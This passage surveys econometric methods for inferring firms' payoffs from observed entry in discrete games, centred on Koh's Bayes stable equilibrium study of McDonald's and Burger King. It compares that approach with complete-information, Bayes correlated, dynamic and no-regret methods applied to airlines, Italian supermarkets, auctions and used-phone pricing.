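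With the same payoffs and grid, and each chain knowing at least its own shock, the BCE set is not empty. An economist could therefore keep the assumption that the chains are well informed by giving up the assumption that their choices are stable. But the presence of a Burger King would then have to lower McDonald's payoff by at least 2.11, more than the presence of many eating places could raise it (at most 1.68). Such a large effect is hard to reconcile with two chains that operate side by side for years, so Koh's decision to weaken the information assumption seems better.

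The empty set also casts some doubt on the estimates for an informed McDonald's. When a model is slightly wrong, few parameter values may fit all 128 kinds of tract, so the intervals can be narrow because the model barely fits, not because the estimates are precise. Koh's wide intervals around the frequencies reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### How much stability adds

Koh reports that the BSE set is 5% of the size of the BCE set when nothing is assumed about information. This figure compares the smallest boxes that contain each set, and the intervals he prints imply about 6.5%. Most of the reduction comes from the two competition effects, whose intervals are about half as long under BSE. Several of the other intervals hardly change.

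If McDonald's knows its own shock, Koh gives the ratio as zero to five decimal places. The ratio calculated from the printed intervals is about one in four million, although the typical interval is a little over a quarter as long under BSE as under BCE. The difference matters because under BCE she cannot tell whether McDonald's hurts Burger King, or whether low access to healthy food attracts the chains.

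The intervals are approximate. In theory every BSE interval lies inside the corresponding BCE interval, but some in Koh's results do not. With an informed McDonald's, for example, the upper end of the interval for Burger King's effect on McDonald's is −0.14 under BSE but −0.17 under BCE. The random walk that explores each set evidently did not reach some edges, so the true BSE intervals may also be somewhat wider than the printed ones.

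### Supermarkets in Mississippi

Koh used the estimates to predict what would happen if supermarkets opened in Mississippi's *food deserts*, which are low-income tracts with low access to healthy food. Of the state's 329 urban tracts, 185 were food deserts in 2010. Koh changed the low-access variable from yes to no in all 185 and calculated the range of outcomes consistent with the estimates, assuming McDonald's knows its own shock.

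| | Observed | BSE before | BSE after | BCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of chains | 0.47 | 0.28 to 1.01 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 1.17 |
| Chance that McDonald's is in | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Chance that Burger King is in | 0.17 | 0 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance that neither is in | 0.64 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.97 |

Koh concludes that McDonald's, which was in 30% of these tracts, would be in at most 23% after the change. The average number of chains could rise or fall by as much as 0.32. The ranges for Burger King are too wide to support any conclusion, because the model assumes nothing about what Burger King knows. Under BCE, even McDonald's could become more common.

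The 7-point fall is the difference between McDonald's observed share before the change and its predicted share afterwards. The observed share is near the top of the range the model predicts before the change, so Mississippi's tracts may suit McDonald's better than similar tracts elsewhere. If so, its share after the change would probably also be higher than predicted, and the true fall could be smaller than 7 points.

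A rough calculation from the observed share avoids this problem. Suppose the 185 tracts differ only in their shocks and Burger King's presence does not change. If McDonald's is profitable in 30% of them and low access then lowers its payoff by the estimated 0.25 to 0.54, it remains profitable in 14% to 22%. That is a fall of 8 to 16 points, so Koh's figure is reasonable if the estimated effect is right.

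That effect is less certain than its interval suggests. Only 14% of urban tracts have good access to healthy food, and they are divided among 64 of the 128 kinds, averaging about 124 tracts each. At that size, Koh's intervals extend about 0.17 on either side of the observed frequencies. Much of the precision therefore probably comes from the assumption that low access has the same effect in every kind of tract. Tracts without a supermarket may also differ from others in ways that the model leaves out, such as how many residents drive. A new supermarket would not change those differences, and it might bring in shoppers who also buy burgers. Koh notes that he leaves out how supermarkets would respond and how changes in one tract would affect its neighbours.

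## Other ways of inferring preferences from observed play

To estimate the burger chains' payoffs, Koh had to assume what the chains know and whether they would change their choices after seeing each other's. Economists studying other markets have made different assumptions on both points. Many of their methods allow players to regret their choices after seeing the others', which is a drawback where choices are public and last for years.

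### Airlines that know each other's profits

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, studied 2,742 US markets, each a trip between two airports. They assumed that every airline knows all the airlines' profits in a market, including the parts an economist cannot see, and that the airlines serving it are in a pure Nash equilibrium. They took each market to be in long-run equilibrium without explaining how it got there, much as Koh does with burger chains.

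Earlier studies usually assumed that all competitors do equal harm. The number of firms in equilibrium is then unique, even if their identities are not, and ordinary statistical methods work. Ciliberto and Tamer let the harm depend on the competitor. A market might then support either one large airline or two small ones, so the number of firms is also ambiguous. For each possible set of airlines, their model gives a lowest and a highest probability. The lowest counts only the cases where that set is the only equilibrium, and the highest counts every case where it is an equilibrium. In the example with normal shocks, these limits were 0.304 and 0.421 for firm 1 alone. Ciliberto and Tamer looked for parameter values that put the observed frequencies between the limits.

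American's presence in a market lowered a competitor's payoff by 8.8 to 10.9 on the model's scale, and a low-cost airline's presence lowered it by 14.6 to 19.6. In 52% of markets, the estimated model had equilibria with different numbers of airlines. The observed set of airlines was one of the model's equilibria in only 33% of markets. The model also predicted that repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that limited flights from Dallas Love Field to Texas and a few other states, would open more routes from there. This prediction is a weak test of the model because ending a restriction on flights would be expected to add routes anyway.

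In a pure Nash outcome no airline regrets its choice, so the method suits routes that airlines keep for years. It can give wrong estimates if airlines are unsure of their own profits, or if routes depend on each other. Ciliberto and Tamer cite a theoretical result that an airline with a large presence at an airport should keep a route from there even if the route loses money. An economist who assumed that every surviving route is profitable would overestimate the profit on such a route. Ciliberto and Tamer allow for part of this by letting an airline's airport presence affect its profit on each route, but they take the rest of its network as given.

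*Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) computes all the Nash equilibria of each game, including those in which firms randomise. Settled markets are unlikely to be in equilibria with randomisation, because firms that randomise often regret the result.

*Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2020) added fares to the airline model. Airlines choose which markets to enter, so the markets where economists see their fares are not a random sample. Estimates of how demand responds to fares were biased when they ignored this. Routes can last for years while fares change daily, so stability may be a good assumption for entry but not for prices.

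### Firms that know only their own profits

Other economists use Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) and assume that each firm knows only its own shock, as Seim (2006) did. Each firm then responds to the probability that its rival enters. If similar markets all follow the same equilibrium, the economist can estimate this probability from how often the rival enters in those markets, and then estimate each firm's payoff as in a single-agent decision problem.

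Assuming Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) goes wrong in settled markets. In the example with normal shocks, the true effect of a rival is −1 and each firm is in 38.8% of markets. An economist who uses BNE assumes that a firm enters when its shock is at least $-0.388k$, where $k$ is the effect of a rival. This has probability $\Phi(0.388k)$, which equals 0.388 when $k$ is −0.74, so she underestimates how much the firms harm each other. Her model would also predict that 15% of markets have both firms, when the true share is 2.5%.

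The error is worse if the firms' shocks are positively correlated but the researcher assumes they are independent. Firms then share more markets than they would by chance because they like the same places, and she may conclude that they benefit from each other's presence.

### Italian supermarkets under three assumptions

Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, show how much depends on assumptions about information. They studied 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy in 2013. The players are three kinds of supermarket group: cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French multinationals. Each decides whether to run at least one store of 1,500 square metres or more. Magnolfi and Roncoroni asked whether large shopping malls, which have their own grocery stores, drive these groups away.

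Besides pure Nash equilibrium and Bayes Nash equilibrium (BNE), they used Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), which covers every BNE that could arise if each group knows at least its own shocks.

| | Own shock only (BNE) | All shocks (pure Nash) | At least own shock (BCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a rival group | very weak or positive | negative, mostly mild | negative, possibly large |
| Effect of a large mall | negative | negative for two of the three kinds of group | could be positive or negative |
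| Correlation of shocks | none, by assumption | very high | positive |
| Markets with at least two groups if small markets lost their malls | more | more | could be more or fewer |

Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) allows larger competitive effects than complete information does, because under BCE a group might have entered a market without expecting its rival to enter. Under complete information, groups always foresee their rivals' entry, so large effects are hard to reconcile with the markets where they both operate.

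Magnolfi and Roncoroni also assume that every group that found a market profitable had been able to enter it by 2013. If so, the groups probably also had time to respond to each other, and assuming stability could rule out some of the largest competitive effects. BCE would still be valid, but it doesn't use the fact that the groups can see each other. But Italian zoning rules can delay a new store considerably, so some markets may not have settled.

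In theory, the parameter values that fit under complete information should lie inside the BCE set, but some of the estimated ones lie outside it. Magnolfi and Roncoroni say that sampling error could explain this, or that the assumption of complete information could be false. If it is false, there might be no parameter values that fit under complete information, as happened with the burger chains.

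*Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014) puts complete and private information into one model and applies it to the entry and exit of grocery stores. Firms receive both public and private signals, and Grieco estimates the precision of each from the data. He finds that more restrictive assumptions can give qualitatively misleading predictions. According to Magnolfi and Roncoroni, his data reject purely private information.

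Intermediate information does not remove regret. Suppose that in the two-type game a public report reveals both shocks with probability $v$. The firms settle on one entrant if the report shows that both shocks are good, and they play the BNE if there is no report. Both firms are then in the market with probability $(1-v)/4$, so some regret remains unless $v=1$. Magnolfi and Roncoroni add that earlier models, including Grieco's, do not allow for the differences in how well informed firms are that matter in their market. Koh prefers to assume one such difference, that McDonald's knows more than Burger King.

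### Why small errors about information matter

Even an economist who is almost right about the players' information can be wrong about their behaviour. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) gives an example with two players, two actions and two equally likely states. The players do best by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other, but neither knows the state. Every pair of actions therefore gives each player 1/2 on average, so every strategy profile is a BNE. A game that differs slightly from this one has only one BNE, and as the difference shrinks, its outcome approaches a BCE of the original game that is not a BNE.

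Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE) can also include outcomes that BNE excludes here. Suppose that the players always choose the same action in the first state and different actions in the second, with each action equally likely. The two actions together reveal the state, although each alone reveals nothing about it. Neither player wants to change actions, so this is a BSE as well as a BCE. It is not a BNE, because the players' strategies cannot depend on a state that neither knows.

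### Sealed bids and secret ballots

BCE suits situations where players cannot respond to each other's choices, such as sealed-bid auctions. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses it to infer what bidders think an item is worth, and illustrates the method with auctions of offshore oil leases.

For example, suppose that two companies bid in whole millions for leases that are worth the same to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In the data, both companies always bid 1. If a lease is worth $v$ on average, each company expects to earn $(v-1)/2$. If neither can gain by changing its bid, $v$ is at least 1, because bidding 0 would earn nothing, and at most 3, because bidding 2 would win every time and earn $v-2$. If the companies might know nothing about the value of each lease, only the average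 value has to lie between 1 and 3, and some leases could be worthless. If they know each lease's value exactly, every lease must be worth between 1 and 3.

In general, checking whether a distribution of values fits the bids is a linear program, as in Koh's method. Companies can have different information and play different equilibria in different auctions. Tamer and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, that bounds a lease's average value without using the full distribution of bids. In one example, the earlier bound is twice as wide as theirs.

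*Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2019) applies BCE to people who decide alone, using a survey of voters after the 2017 UK general election. In the model, voters know how far each party is from their own position on a few popular issues, but may be unsure about other things, such as the quality of the candidates. Several conclusions that follow if all voters are fully informed, or if none are, were not clearly supported when Gualdani and Sinha made no assumption about what else voters know. In a simulation where voters knew everything, fewer abstained, and the Conservative and Labour parties lost votes.

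Assuming stability would add nothing here, because BSE and BCE are identical for a single player.

### Predictions when information stays the same

Predictions about a new policy also depend on what happens to players' information. Suppose a firm earns 1 by investing in a good market and loses 1 by investing in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The firm invests half the time, which could be because it knows which markets are good or because it knows nothing and tosses a coin. If the government now pays 0.2 to every firm that invests, investing is worthwhile when the chance of a good market is at least 0.4.

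If the firm's information can change when the policy does, the firm might invest as little as 17% of the time, because new reports could keep it out of all the bad markets and two-thirds of the good ones. If its information stays the same, it must invest at least half the time, because it is still willing to invest whenever it was willing to without the subsidy. In both cases it might invest all the time.

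In 2019, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris developed a general method for holding information fixed when the game changes. They imagine a mediator who makes two recommendations to each player, one for the observed game and one for the changed game. The players must be willing to follow both, and the recommendations for the observed game must reproduce the data.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni used this method to predict how removing the mall would affect eight small Italian markets that had a mall but no supermarket. Their predicted ranges were on average 20% narrower than when information could change, and 35% narrower for the chance that independent Italian groups enter. In most of the markets, the highest possible number of groups fell without the mall, which suggests that malls may help supermarkets. The ranges were still wide, mainly because many equilibria are possible. Even fixing all the payoff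 parameters at a single estimate shrank the ranges by only about 40%.

Koh's predictions for Mississippi let the chains' information change with the policy. Holding that information fixed is harder in a BSE, because players also learn from the outcome, which the policy changes.

### The order of entry, learning and mistaken beliefs

If economists know when each firm entered, they can model the entry process directly. Yoon (2020), in *Identification of Sequential Games*, studied Walmart and Kmart under private information and found that they entered in sequence in a significant portion of markets. Koh applied his later method, which assumes complete information and pure Nash play, to the same two chains. Walmart was in 48% of the markets he studied and Kmart was in 19%.

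In a sequential model, the follower can respond to the leader, but the leader may still regret its choice. In the informed-leader game, if firm 1 chooses first, firm 2 follows it into good markets, which is the stable outcome. If firm 2 chooses first, the result is the BNE, in which firm 2 regrets staying out of the good markets. So a sequential model leads to stable outcomes only if the firms move in the right order or can move again.

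Yang's dynamic model of burger chains in Canada includes learning. It requires data on the same markets over many years, whereas BSE needs data from only one date. Yang's model can explain how a market reached its outcome, but only with more assumptions about the process.

All these models assume that firms judge each other correctly. Aguirregabiria and Magesan, who studied McDonald's and Burger King in Britain, are among the economists who drop this assumption. As Koh explains, these economists assume that they know what information firms have but that firms may draw the wrong conclusions from it. Koh instead assumes that firms draw the right conclusions from information the economist doesn't know.

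Seeing rivals' actions corrects a player's mistaken beliefs about those actions, but may not correct mistaken beliefs about what the rivals know. In the informed-leader game, for example, firm 2 underestimates firm 1's research.

### Regret averaged over time

Some economists do not assume equilibrium at all. They assume that players learn from experience and do reasonably well in the long run. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, developed such a method for sellers that use pricing software. In computer science, *regret* is the difference between what a player earned over many periods and what the best single action would have earned in the same periods. For the $N$ periods of a game, the regret of player $i$ when its signal is $t_i$ is

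$$\max_{a_i'}\;\frac1N\sum_{n:\,t_{i,n}=t_i}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i,n},\omega_n)-u_i(a_n,\omega_n)\big],$$

where $a_n$ and $\omega_n$ are the outcome and the state in period $n$. "No regret" means that this average is no more than zero in the long run. A player can satisfy the condition and still regret many individual choices.

Matching pennies shows the difference between regret in each round and regret on average. If two people repeatedly toss their coins, the loser of each round wishes they had shown the other side. But always showing the same side would also have won about half the rounds, so neither player has regret on average. The game has no stable outcome, yet both players satisfy the no-regret condition. If payoffs are private values and the same stable outcome occurs in every period, no player has regret in either sense.

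Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) proved that players have no regret on average exactly when their long-run frequencies of play approach the set of Bayes *coarse* correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead of the mediator's recommendations. For example, a seller who sometimes charges $300 and sometimes $320 has no regret if no single fixed price would have earned more. An earlier version by Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021) used a stronger condition, under which the seller also could not have earned more by replacing $300 with another price every time it charged $300, without changing its other choices. Play that meets this stronger condition approaches the set of BCE.

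Lomys and Magnolfi applied their method to 259,102 daily prices for individual phones on Swappa, an online marketplace for used phones, from July to December 2023. They focused on the largest sellers, which set prices often and are the most likely to use software. These sellers' costs were $56 to $90 below the prices on centralised platforms, which buy phones and resell them. The sellers' average markups were $21 to $51 per phone, lower than those of Gazelle, a centralised reseller.

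Without further assumptions about how quickly players learn, the method needs a great deal of data. In a simulated game between two sellers, the true standard deviation of costs was 1. With 500,000 periods of data, Lomys and Magnolfi could not rule out values as high as 9.3. With 4 million, they could narrow the range to 0.83 to 1.61. A burger chain that decides about a tract once in many years produces far too little data.

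Researchers have tested regret-based methods in experiments, where they know the players' true payoffs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had people bid in an advertising auction and concluded that the weaker assumption of low regret was enough to estimate their values. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) assumes that players are more likely to act in ways that lead to lower regret. In 11 of 12 simple games, its typical error in estimating a payoff was smaller than that of a method based on Nash equilibrium. In one of those 11, the error was 2.08 instead of 4.36. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) compared quantal regret with four methods based on psychological models of behaviour. Those methods were close to the truth more often but made some large errors, so quantal regret did better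 overall.

The 12 games have no stable outcomes because their only equilibria involve randomising, so the results provide little evidence of how well methods based on stability would recover payoffs in settled markets. An experiment could test this by letting people see each other's choices and revise them until nobody wanted to change.

### Choosing an assumption and testing it

Koh recommends BSE over other methods if firms' choices look like best responses to what they see their rivals doing, the choices last for reasons other than the high cost of changing them, and the data cover many markets at one date.

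| Facts about the market | Data | Suitable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals see each other and can change course cheaply | many markets at one date | BSE, or pure Nash if each firm knows its own profit |
| Choices are final before anyone sees the others' | many auctions or new markets | BCE, or BNE if the players' information is known |
| Changing course is expensive, or firms are still learning | the same markets over many years | a dynamic model |
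| Players make frequent choices and learn from the results | a long record for each player | low average regret |

An economist can test whether stability is a good assumption by following markets from the first wave of entry. If firms first choose without seeing each other and later adjust, the share of markets with both firms should fall, from 12.9% to 2.5% in the example with normal shocks. If the share hardly changes, firms may rarely regret their choices, or changing them may be too expensive. Markets where leases are about to end can help distinguish these explanations, because leaving then costs little.

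Firms' responses to their rivals also provide evidence. Suppose firm 1 closes all its outlets because its parent company goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to these markets. In the two-type game, if neither firm has priority, firm 2 has a good shock in a third of the markets where firm 1 was alone, so it should enter those. In the informed-leader game, firm 2 should stay in the markets they shared, because it learns nothing about them from the bankruptcy. But if firm 1 closes a single outlet without explanation, firm 2 should take this as bad news and may leave too. If firm 2 often left after unexplained closures but not after bankruptcies, that would be evidence that it learns from firm 1, provided we could rule out a local decline that both firms saw for themselves.

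Finally, she can check whether any parameter values fit the data. Every BSE is a BCE, so comparing the parameter values that fit under each, with the same assumptions about information, helps locate a problem.

| Do any values fit under BSE? | Under BCE? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | the data do not reject stability |
| No | Yes | the market is not stable, the firms know less than assumed, or the payoff formula is wrong |
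| No | No | the firms know less than assumed, or the payoff formula is wrong |

The burger chains are in the second row if each is assumed to know its own shock. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that economists could reject assumptions about information in a similar way, though they do not develop a formal test. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) studies how to test what players know.

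Finding parameter values that fit the data is weak support for an assumption that rules out very little, as when Koh allowed for the possibility that both burger chains knew nothing.
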